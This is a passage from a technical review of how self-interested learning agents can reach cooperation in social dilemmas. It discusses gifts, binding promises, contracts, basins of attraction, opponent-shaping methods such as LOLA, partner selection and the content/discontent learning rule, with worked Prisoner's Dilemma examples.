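Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where two agents that hunt together get 2 each and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the risk level. At −6, hunting is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 7/8 likely to hunt. An agent could give 10 points at a time. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with all agents hunting.

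| | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk (−2)** | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **Medium risk (−6)** | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| **High risk (−10)** | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| **Medium risk, four agents** | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| **Medium risk, ten rounds** | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky, but most runs still ended with the agents foraging. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. This can't fully explain the single-round games, because the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift gives it no extra reason to hunt. The extra actions must affect learning in some other way, which makes it hard to predict where else they would help.

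### Promises that need no consent

Formal contracts need everyone's approval. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analysed a looser arrangement in which each agent can bind itself to payments without the others' consent. Before the game, the agents simultaneously announce binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on the actions they then take.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator −1. If each agent promises the other 2 points for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the first agent has a better promise available. It can offer the second agent 1.1 points for every agent that cooperates, itself included. If the second agent keeps its original promise, they face this game:

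| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **First agent defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first agent has arranged to lose so much reward if it cooperates that it will certainly defect. The second agent then cooperates to gain 0.1 points, and the first gets 2.9 instead of 2. The second agent can do the same to the first, so the two original promises are not an equilibrium.

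Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test. An agent's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. In a two-agent game, an outcome can be an equilibrium without randomised choices only if it gives both agents at least their solo payoffs, because either agent can cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back and then add its own. No outcome in the example passes, because the two solo payoffs of 3 add up to 6 and the agents can produce at most 4 points between them.

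The result depends on the exact payoffs. In our usual Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can defect and pay the other just over 1 point to cooperate, which leaves it with almost 3 − 1 = 2. Mutual cooperation also gives it 2, and so only just passes the test. Mutual defection fails, because an agent that expects 1 point would rather pay the other to cooperate. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, each solo payoff would be 2.5 and mutual cooperation would fail too.

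A promise to pay can even work as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, where two drivers can swerve or go straight. If only the first driver swerves, the drivers get 1 and 2 points, the best total available. If only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0, and if both go straight, each loses 10. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 points if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Swerving would then leave the first driver worse off than a crash, so it goes straight and the second driver has to swerve. Compared with the outcome with the best total, the first driver gains 1 point and the second loses 2, and the promised payment is never made.

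### Repairing unilateral promises

One fix is to add a third agent. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more agents, promises can sustain any outcome that leaves no agent worse off than in some equilibrium of the base game. Suppose an agent promises to pay a large sum M to each of two others if it defects. One of them could try to cancel this promise by offering to reimburse the defector, but it would have to pay 2M and would receive only M. The third agent needn't play the game, so two agents could use an outsider to hold a deposit. This works less well if agents can form groups, because the other agents together can still cancel the promise.

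Another fix is to restrict what agents may promise. In Hal Varian's 1994 mechanism, each agent can only offer to pay the other for cooperating, so it can't use a promise to commit itself to defecting. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) gives the conditions under which such offers lead to cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Offers of 2 points each meet these conditions in Jackson and Wilkie's example, where unrestricted promises fail.

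However, offers can't be too generous. In our usual game, offers of 1.5 points each would make cooperation the better choice for both agents. But either agent could then cut its offer to 1.2, still get the other to cooperate and keep the difference. Only offers of exactly 1 point each satisfy the conditions, and they leave both agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) compares such rewards with penalties that agents set for their own defection, and finds that in some Prisoner's Dilemmas only one of the two induces cooperation.

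Charness and colleagues tested offers of promised payments on people, using three Prisoner's Dilemmas with uneven payoffs. Participants cooperated 43% to 68% of the time when they could make offers, and 11% to 18% of the time when they couldn't. Suitable offers turned the dilemma into a game with both a good and a bad equilibrium, and people were most likely to cooperate when the two offers were identical.

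Geffner and colleagues keep the wide choice of promises and change the procedure instead. In the simplest version, all agents vote after making their promises, and a single objection cancels everything. Since agents may not be able to cancel one another's binding promises in practice, Geffner and colleagues also propose a version in small steps:

1. Each agent adds promises, up to a fixed cap, to pay other agents or to destroy some of its own payoff.
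2. Everyone sees the new promises.
3. The agents vote on whether to continue. If they all agree, they return to step 1. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

In one of their examples, two agents choose between A and B. If both choose A they get 0 each, if both choose B they get 10 and −3, and if they choose differently they lose 2 each. The second agent does better with A whatever the first does, so without payments both choose A. If each round's promise is capped at 1 point, the first agent can promise the second 1 more point for (B, B) in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs there to 4 and 3. If either agent departs from the plan, they stop making promises and choose A. One round of promises is too small to upset the equilibrium at A, so the threat to return to it stays credible.

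Geffner and colleagues prove that their protocol can reach any division of the highest possible welfare that gives every agent more than it got in the original equilibrium, provided that a sufficiently small promise can't disrupt that equilibrium. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, this means any division of 4 points in which each agent gets more than 1. The protocol doesn't select one of these divisions, and they acknowledge that agents may not reach an optimal outcome. They suggest a default, such as equal shares. Letting only one agent propose settles the division immediately, but in that agent's favour.

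### Teaching agents to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five main games. In each game, the proposer chose only one number in the contract.

| Game | The dilemma | The contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defecting pays more than cooperating | Defectors pay the others |
| **Public Goods** | Investments earn 20% for the group but lose money for the investor | Agents pay the others for each unit they don't invest |
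| **Harvest** | Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so greedy eating reduces later harvests | Agents pay the others for eating an apple in a sparse area |
| **Cleanup** | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| **Emergency Merge** | Cars want to merge ahead of an ambulance, although each step of delay costs them 1 point and the ambulance 100 | The ambulance pays cars according to how far behind it they stay |

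In Emergency Merge, the cars lose reward by letting the ambulance through, so they have no reason to do it unless they receive reward in return. In Public Goods, an agent in a group of N gets back 1.2/N of each unit it invests, so investing everything becomes worthwhile when the agent must give up more than 1 − 1.2/N points for each unit it doesn't invest. This threshold is 0.4 points with two agents and 0.85 with eight.

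Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracting with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. In gifting, selfish agents could also give reward away. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximise welfare. They ran each setup five times with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1 million steps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods. For the three larger games, the paper's text gives 10 million steps, but the caption to the results chart gives 5 million.

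Training the agents directly on the contracting game worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where welfare was far higher than with separate training or gifts. It also worked in Emergency Merge, but less well in Harvest and in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents had to learn how to act under contracts and what those contracts were worth at the same time. On their account, agents early in training didn't yet know how to act under a contract, so they misjudged its worth, and the proposer could settle on a poor contract before they learned better.

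Their solution, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits the training into two phases.

1. The algorithm draws contracts at random and puts them into force without a vote. The agents learn how to play under each contract, and so what it is worth to them.
2. The algorithm freezes this behaviour and trains only the proposals and the votes. To make learning easier, it uses the probability that agents accept a contract rather than single yes-or-no votes, and it counts only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer.

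According to the main text, the first phase takes up an arbitrarily chosen 90% of training, but an appendix appears to describe a different split.

With MOCA, agents in the three larger games almost always did at least as well as under joint training, and sometimes much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the agents had enough room to avoid each other. In Public Goods with larger groups, MOCA did worse than both joint training and simple contracting. Christoffersen and colleagues think the best behaviour there is so easy to learn that an early preference for certain contracts helps.

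These results show that selfish learners can use contracts to escape a dilemma, but the evidence is weaker than it looks for three reasons. First, joint training isn't an upper limit on welfare. The number of joint actions a single controller has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents, so contracts can beat joint training simply because the controller learned badly. Second, welfare is a poor measure of cooperation in the larger Prisoner's Dilemmas. With four agents, full cooperation gives each of them 4 points, for a total of 16. If three defect, they get 5 each and the cooperator gets 0, so the total falls only to 15. Third, MOCA's agents can't refuse contracts during the first phase of training. Someone has to impose this phase on all the agents before they can choose freely, which may be hard to arrange when they have different owners.

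### Learning what to pay for

Later work has tried to remove the need for hand-built contracts. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses the economic theory of a principal who pays an agent to do a task but sees only the result. Payments are never negative, so the principal can't fine the agent.

One of their examples shows how such a contract works for a single decision. An agent can make an effort, which costs it 0.8 points and succeeds 90% of the time, or do nothing, which costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 points to the principal. If the principal pays b points for success, effort is worthwhile for the agent when 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, or b ≥ 1. By paying 1 point for success, the principal gets 0.5 points on average instead of about 0.16, and the agent gets 0.1 instead of 0. The agent keeps part of the gain because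 the principal can't charge it a signing fee.

In a longer task, the principal offers a new contract at every step. The method works out the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given that response, and repeats. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within T + 1 repetitions in a task of T steps, if the rules of the task are known. When they aren't, neural networks learn the agent's responses and the principal's contracts from experience.

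They then applied the method to a Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent gets five times as much reward from a coin of its own colour as from one of the other agent's. An outside principal tried to maximise welfare while paying as little as possible. For the same total subsidy, its learned payments produced significantly higher welfare than a simpler, hand-coded scheme modelled on Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts. Learning when to pay can therefore replace some of the designer's work. But this principal brings in reward from outside the game and the agents have no vote, so it is closer to a planner than to a party in a contract between equals.

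*History Matters* (2026) studies payments between the agents themselves. Two independent learners took turns having the chance to help, over 5,000 episodes of 20 steps each. Without payments, both learned to refuse. When they could transfer money, both helped on all ten of their turns in every episode. This confirms that simple learners can use payments when the deal is easy to find, but the game is small and its steps follow a fixed order, so it doesn't test difficult bargaining much. In more open settings, agents may also have to write the terms themselves. The language models in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) were able to do this.

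## Whether self-interested learners find the added equilibrium

An added equilibrium is of little use if learners don't reach it or don't stay there. It may be unstable, meaning that learners near it drift away after a small disturbance. Or it may be stable, but learning that starts from random or uncooperative policies ends somewhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues' networks had this second problem when they started from random policies.

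### A basin of attraction in numbers

Take a large population in which a share x of the agents plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Agents meet at random, and each pair plays our repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.8. The payoffs are the same as with grim trigger: 10 each for two tit-for-tat players, 5 each for two defectors, and 7 for the defector and 4 for the other agent in a mixed pair. The average payoffs are

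tit-for-tat: 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x

always defect: 7x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 2x.

Tit-for-tat earns more than defection when 4x > 1, or x > 1/4. At a 20% share, for example, tit-for-tat earns 5.2 and defection 5.4, while at 30% they earn 5.8 and 5.6. If agents gradually switch to whichever policy earns more, tit-for-tat spreads from any starting share above 1/4 (the basin of attraction of cooperation) and dies out from any share below it.

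In general, the boundary is (1 − δ)/δ. An agent deciding whether to risk grim trigger faces the same threshold, except that here it is a share of actual agents rather than a belief about one of them.

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Share of tit-for-tat players needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

Longer interactions shrink the basin of defection but never remove it, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always does worse than they do. Two tit-for-tat players, however, may do better than the defectors. In a population of 50 with δ = 0.99, they expect about 101.1 points each and the defectors about 100.1. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a similar argument to explain why cooperation often emerges in evolutionary models, where a mutant that reciprocates may meet another, but not between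 two learners, who have only each other to play with.

The cooperative end of the range is not entirely secure either. Among tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates also earns 10, so the number of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. A defector earns 15 against each unconditional cooperator, so once these cooperators make up more than 3/8 of the population, a defector earns more than 10 on average and defection can spread again.

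### Which equilibria are learnable at all

Songzi Du (*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, 2026) studies which equilibria a learning process could settle on. He considers myopic processes, which never move in a direction that lowers the expected payoff against current play and which stop at any Nash equilibrium. He calls an equilibrium learnable if at least one such process stays close to it and converges to it from every nearby starting point.

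Each equilibrium has an index, which is +1 or −1 in games without special coincidences among the payoffs. In a symmetric two-agent game, the index can be calculated by adding a constant that makes all payoffs positive, then finding the sign of the determinant of the part of the payoff table that covers the policies in use. If the number of policies in use is even, the sign is reversed.

For tit-for-tat and "always defect" at δ = 0.8, the two equilibria that use a single policy both have an index of +1, because their determinants are the positive payoffs 10 and 5. The third equilibrium mixes the two policies, with a 1/4 share of tit-for-tat. Its determinant, 10 × 5 − 4 × 7 = 22, is also positive, and reversing the sign gives an index of −1.

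Earlier work had shown that only equilibria with an index of +1 can be learnable. Du proves the converse for symmetric two-agent games without such coincidences, so in those games an equilibrium is learnable exactly when its index is +1. Since the indices in a game add up to +1, this condition rules out roughly half the equilibria. In our example it rules out only the mixture, which is the boundary between the two basins, and leaves both cooperation and defection.

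Learnability in this sense is a weak guarantee. An equilibrium counts as learnable if a single suitable process converges to it, and Du's proof constructs a process to fit each equilibrium. That process may look nothing like the algorithm a developer uses. The definition also covers only nearby starting points, so learners can fail to reach a learnable equilibrium unless they start very close to it. The result also excludes games with ties, such as the tie between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation that allowed the drift described above.

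### Two learners starting from scratch

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether two selfish agents would learn to cooperate when their policy space allowed it. The agents saw what both had done in the previous round, so a policy had to cover four situations. The policy space includes tit-for-tat, grim trigger and "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Each game began as if both agents had just cooperated and had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average.

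Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point a round, and mutual defection gave 0. A lone defector gained w points and a lone cooperator lost 1.5w. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried different values of w. The agents learned by policy gradient, which makes small changes to a policy in the direction that seems to raise its payoff.

They report that cooperation emerged reliably only when it was already the better choice in a single round. However, with the payoffs they give, their example of such a game (w = 0.5) is a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the other agent also cooperates. An agent that cooperates with a defector still loses 0.75 points. The learners did not reliably find cooperation in any of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, although Lerer and Peysakhovich chose conditions under which people do find it.

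Their explanation is that, when the policy space is large, constant defection often has a larger basin of attraction than the policies that maintain cooperation. A learner that starts from scratch faces a partner with a random policy, and random policies rarely reciprocate. If tit-for-tat and "always defect" were the only policies, tit-for-tat would have the larger basin at w = 2, since it does better if the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player is above one in seven.

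A formula in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by Wolfe and Plotkin, makes this more precise. They study policies that consist of two numbers:

- reciprocity p, the probability of cooperating after the other agent cooperated;
- forgiveness q, the probability of cooperating after the other agent defected.

Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other b. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, c is 1 and b is 2. Suppose an agent raises its long-run rate of cooperation by a small amount. Its partner's rate then changes by p − q times that amount, where p and q belong to the partner. For each extra unit of cooperation, the agent pays c and gets back b(p − q), so cooperating more is worthwhile only if

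p − q > c/b.

In our game, an agent has a reason to cooperate more only if p − q exceeds 1/2. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. Two agents with random policies both have such a reason in only one case out of 64. In most of the others, at least one starts by cooperating less.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, measured how often pairs of selfish learners reach mutual cooperation. They used our Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 point subtracted from every payoff, and policies that again depend on both agents' previous moves. Each learner tried small random changes to its policy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting policies, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started with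 "always defect" never left it, however large the benefit of cooperation.

### Learners that keep exploring

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If it also acts at random with a fixed probability ε, these random actions will eventually disrupt any pattern of play it settles into. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure what share of the time two such agents cooperate, rather than whether they converge to cooperation.

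With a memory of one round, such agents have three possible equilibria in which both use the same policy: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Only win-stay, lose-shift leads to stable cooperation, because after an accidental defection both agents defect for one round and then cooperate again. Under grim trigger, an accidental defection ends cooperation. Grim trigger was almost absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations.

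Agents leave an equilibrium when a run of accidents reverses the order of an agent's two estimates in some situation. Meylahn and Schäfer assume that this is most likely where the gap between the estimates is smallest. They compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under "always defect", and find that cooperation is more stable when

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]).

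Here R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting alone and S from cooperating alone.

In our Prisoner's Dilemma, the right-hand side is at least 2, so no value of δ is high enough. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in the next round, but the next round may not happen, so the loss doesn't deter defection. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, mutual cooperation would have to be worth more than about 2.85 points instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Grim trigger is already an equilibrium of our game at δ = 0.5.

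Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with 200 million rounds in each run. Its predictions of whether cooperation or defection would dominate scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. This is good support for a formula they derived informally. They did not test values of δ above 0.85, because play often failed to settle into a steady pattern within the time available.

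Other settings also affect whether learners cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how two Q-learners can end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or none, depending on how fast they learn and how much weight they put on future rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner that plays single-round games against a copy of itself. When cooperation and defection are both locally stable, even slight random exploration determines which one the learner mostly plays in the long run.

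### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, a learner instead considers how its own policy affects what the partner will learn. The best-known early method is LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its policy π₁ to raise u₁(π₁, π₂). A LOLA agent changes it to raise

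u₁(π₁, π₂ + Δπ₂),

where Δπ₂ is the change that the partner is about to make if it learns selfishly. Since this change depends on π₁, a LOLA agent has a reason to reciprocate, because doing so makes the partner's next step more cooperative.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) investigates why learning-aware methods can lead to cooperation. Learning-aware agents first learn to extort naive learners, which ignore the effect of their own policies on others. Press and Dyson described this type of extortion policy in 2012.

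For example, suppose an agent in our Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected. Its p − q is 0.6, more than the required 1/2, so a naive partner earns more the more it cooperates. The partner eventually cooperates in every round and averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, barely more than the 1 point from mutual defection. The extorting agent averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Here learning leads to the same unequal split as in the five-round cycle described earlier.

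If two agents with this policy meet, they mostly defect at first. But each faces a partner whose p − q exceeds 1/2, so each earns more by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues found this in experiments where agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.

Whether learning-aware agents come to cooperate depends on which partners they train with. They developed robust cooperation with each other when the group also included naive agents, even if they began by always defecting, but stayed at mutual defection when the group had only learning-aware agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain that, without naive agents in the group, learning-aware agents no longer see how others' learning responds to their behaviour, so they have no evidence that reciprocity would benefit them.

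This also helps to explain LOLA's mixed record. A LOLA agent models its partner as taking selfish learning steps. With only a few steps, the modeled partner stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to shape others, and the agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the modeled partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and both agents then try to extort each other and do badly.

LOLA also needs to know its partner's policy and learning rule, but Meulemans and colleagues' method doesn't. Its agents remember a series of games during which their partners keep learning, and credit each action with its effect on later games. Assigning this credit is difficult because partners usually learn from many games in parallel. A single action barely changes what they learn, but any change affects all the later games. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with an earlier method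 that gives too little weight to later games, the whole group ended up defecting.

They also used a simplified version of Cleanup in which agents could freeze each other for a few steps. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other than agents trained with earlier methods did, but they left most of it to naive partners. Those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods. However, an owner who expects to meet learning-aware agents has little reason to deploy a naive learner, and the training that leads to cooperation depends on having some naive learners.

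### Adapting within a single game

A network that reads the whole history of a game can adapt to its partner without changing its weights. This in-context learning is common in language models. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses it in place of the separate naive learners.

The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Their partner was another learning agent in half of the games and a simple program in the rest. The program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were never told which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two selfish learning algorithms.

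Weis and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only with another learning agent, or if they received a description of their partner at the start. In the full arrangement, agents had to infer from their partner's moves how it would respond, and adapt during the game. This let other agents influence them, much as they could influence a naive learner.

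Separate experiments support this account. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to adapt to each of them. Weis and colleagues then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two agents that had learned extortion trained together, they became cooperative.

The agents in these experiments had purely selfish objectives and didn't need to know anything about each other's learning rules. But someone had to choose their training partners, as in the first phase of contract training. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, so perfectly rational agents would defect throughout, by the backward induction described earlier. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no fixed end. A more capable agent might learn to defect in the last round, and cooperation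 might then unravel.

### Populations with different learning rates

In Wolfe and Plotkin's own study, from October 2026, each of 2,500 selfish learners started with a random reciprocity p and forgiveness q, played against all the others, and repeatedly changed both numbers in the direction that most increased its average payoff. As in our game, the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. The population ended in constant defection when all agents learned at the same rate of 0.2, but when their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which always repays cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

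At first, all agents become less forgiving, because the average agent reciprocates too little to make cooperation worthwhile. Fast learners also lose their reciprocity. Slow learners change less, and by the time they lose their forgiveness, most of the others are already defecting. Defectors give them almost no cooperation to repay, so reciprocity hardly affects their payoff, and slow learners that started with high reciprocity keep it. Eventually no agent forgives, but some still repay cooperation. If enough do, the others gain by becoming more reciprocal too.

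The first of Wolfe and Plotkin's two main theorems covers this unforgiving stage. Let s be an agent's p − q, and give each agent the score (bs − c)(s + 1), which is positive if s is above c/b. If the average score is positive and forgiveness stays at its minimum, every agent reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps, whatever the learning rates. In a population of tit-for-tat players and defectors with b = 1 and c = 1/2, the scores are about 1 and −1/2, so the average is positive if more than about one third of the population plays tit-for-tat.

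The theorem also guarantees that the population will reach constant defection if the average is negative after the positive scores are multiplied by 1/(1 − Ls)², where L is 1 minus twice a small error rate. With the error rate of 0.001 that Wolfe and Plotkin used, this factor is over 60,000 for a tit-for-tat player, so the guarantee doesn't apply if even one of 2,500 agents plays tit-for-tat. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the outcome for a wide range of populations.

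Both simulated populations were in that range when they entered the unforgiving stage. The population with equal learning rates later met the condition for defection. The other left the stage before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, because agents become more forgiving once they encounter enough reciprocity. The theorem therefore helps explain the cooperative result but doesn't prove it.

The second theorem is about populations in which every agent has the highest possible reciprocity. Ignoring the small error rate, the only such population in which no agent gains by changing its forgiveness is the one where everyone forgives with probability 1 − c/b. In that population, p − q equals c/b, so an agent gets the same payoff whatever it does. Each agent earns 0.499 points a round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone cooperated unconditionally and almost nothing if everyone defected.

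This equilibrium is not locally stable, because disturbing even one agent can set the whole population moving away from it. A population can still keep returning to it if its agents learn at different rates. All agents recovered their full reciprocity after a disturbance in 500 simulations with varied learning rates, while none did in 500 simulations with equal rates.

Cooperation was more common when the benefit was large compared with the cost, and the outcome was far more predictable with 1,000 agents than with ten. Even without varied learning rates, a population approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to the learning. But pairs of noisy learners that only ever met each other still ended in mutual defection.

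### Choosing whom to keep playing with

Agents that never reciprocate can still learn to cooperate if cooperators tend to stay together. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses agents whose policy is a single probability of cooperating. Under a rule called out-for-tat, two agents stay together if both cooperated; otherwise, each gets a new partner at random.

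Suppose that an agent plays two rounds before it updates its policy. Cooperating costs c in each round, but cooperating in the first lets the agent keep a partner that cooperated, which is more likely than average to cooperate again. The resulting increase in expected cooperation in the second round equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. On average, agents therefore learn to cooperate more when

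b × variance > 2c.

If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and keeping a partner brings no advantage. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so the condition requires b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give the weaker requirement b > 4c, which seems to count the cost in only one of the two rounds. In our Prisoner's Dilemma b is 2c, so two rounds are not enough. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet.

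Russell and colleagues prove that, on average, the population moves to pure defection if agents always keep their partners or always change them. The reverse of out-for-tat, in which only pairs of defectors stay together, works as well as out-for-tat over two rounds, because an agent that defects risks having to stay with another defector. Under either rule, learning on average stops short of full cooperation, even when the condition holds.

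In simulations of 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, both rules produced one cluster of cooperators and one of defectors. The starting variance of 0.05 was below the variance of about 0.067 that the condition requires, so random variation in learning probably contributed. When all the agents instead started with a 50% chance of cooperating, a higher learning rate made their policies spread out more, and a cluster of cooperators formed.

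The designer imposes these rules, so out-for-tat is an added option only if agents can choose for themselves whether to leave a partner. Russell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which learners had that choice and adopted out-for-tat to avoid exploitation.

### When one partner already reciprocates

Two selfish learners often fail to cooperate because each would have to start reciprocating before the other has given it a reason to. Lerer and Peysakhovich removed this difficulty by fixing one agent's policy. In the Coin Game, a selfish learner paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to take all the coins. Paired with their approximate Markov tit-for-tat agent, it learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more than two selfish learners did. The researchers couldn't repeat the test in their other game, a modified version of Pong, because training was unstable.

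Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat agent had no such success with a naive learner in the same kind of game. This may be because the agent was still learning its own cooperative and punishment policies, so it didn't respond consistently to its partner.

However, the reciprocating agent can learn its policy instead of starting with one. McAvoy and colleagues paired a selfish learner with one that tries to raise the total payoff when the two earn similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when they don't. Most of these pairs reached mutual cooperation, even when both learners started by always defecting. Mutual defection gives them equal but low payoffs, so the second learner begins to cooperate occasionally. As it learns to cooperate conditionally, the selfish learner gains by cooperating too.

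An owner would want to know whether such a learner is worth deploying. McAvoy and colleagues simulated learning rules that spread according to the payoffs they earned. Selfish learning won when agents changed their learning rules about as often as their policies. The less selfish rule repeatedly displaced selfish learning when agents changed rules more slowly, so that each rule had time to show its long-run results.

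## Learning rules designed to reach the best outcome

Selfish learners often fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when their policy spaces contain one. A designer who can choose the learning rule can instead use one that provably brings the group to the outcome with the highest welfare. The proofs assume that every agent follows the rule. If the agents have different owners, the rule also has to be a learning equilibrium in Clifton and Riché's sense, so that no owner gains by installing a different one.

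### Learning from payoffs alone

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) is motivated by wind farms. A turbine that takes more energy from the wind slows the air that reaches the turbines behind it, and engineers can't model this effect precisely. Each turbine has access only to its own setting and output, but the operator wants to maximise the farm's total output.

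A learning rule is uncoupled if it doesn't depend on the other agents' payoff functions, although it may use their actions. It is completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. Such an agent doesn't need to know what game it is playing, or even that other agents exist.

### The content/discontent rule

Marden and colleagues' rule is completely uncoupled. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε controls how random the agents are. In each round:

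1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it experiments with another action. The constant c is at least as large as the number of agents.
2. If a content agent repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, it adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks. It stays content with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the payoff it just received, and becomes discontent if not.
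4. A discontent agent picks an action at random and becomes content with the same probability, ε^(1 − u).

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) applies the rule to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both agents are discontent and happen to cooperate. At ε = 0.01, each becomes content with probability 0.01^0.5, or 10%, so the probability that both do is 1%. The table gives this probability for each outcome.

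| Outcome | Welfare | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| **One defects** | 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.0016% |
| **Both defect** | 0.4 | 0.06% | 0.00004% |

An outcome with total payoff (welfare) W satisfies all n agents with probability ε^(n − W). Multiplying the agents' separate probabilities adds their payoffs in the exponent, so agents that see only their own payoffs can maximise the sum. A smaller ε gives the best outcome a larger advantage. Mutual cooperation is about 16 times as likely as mutual defection to satisfy both agents at ε = 0.01, and about 250 times as likely at ε = 0.0001.

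Once all agents are content, only an experiment can unsettle them, and experiments are equally rare at every outcome. How long agents spend at an outcome therefore depends mainly on how easily they settle there. Marden and colleagues prove that as ε approaches 0, the agents spend almost all their time at outcomes with the highest welfare.

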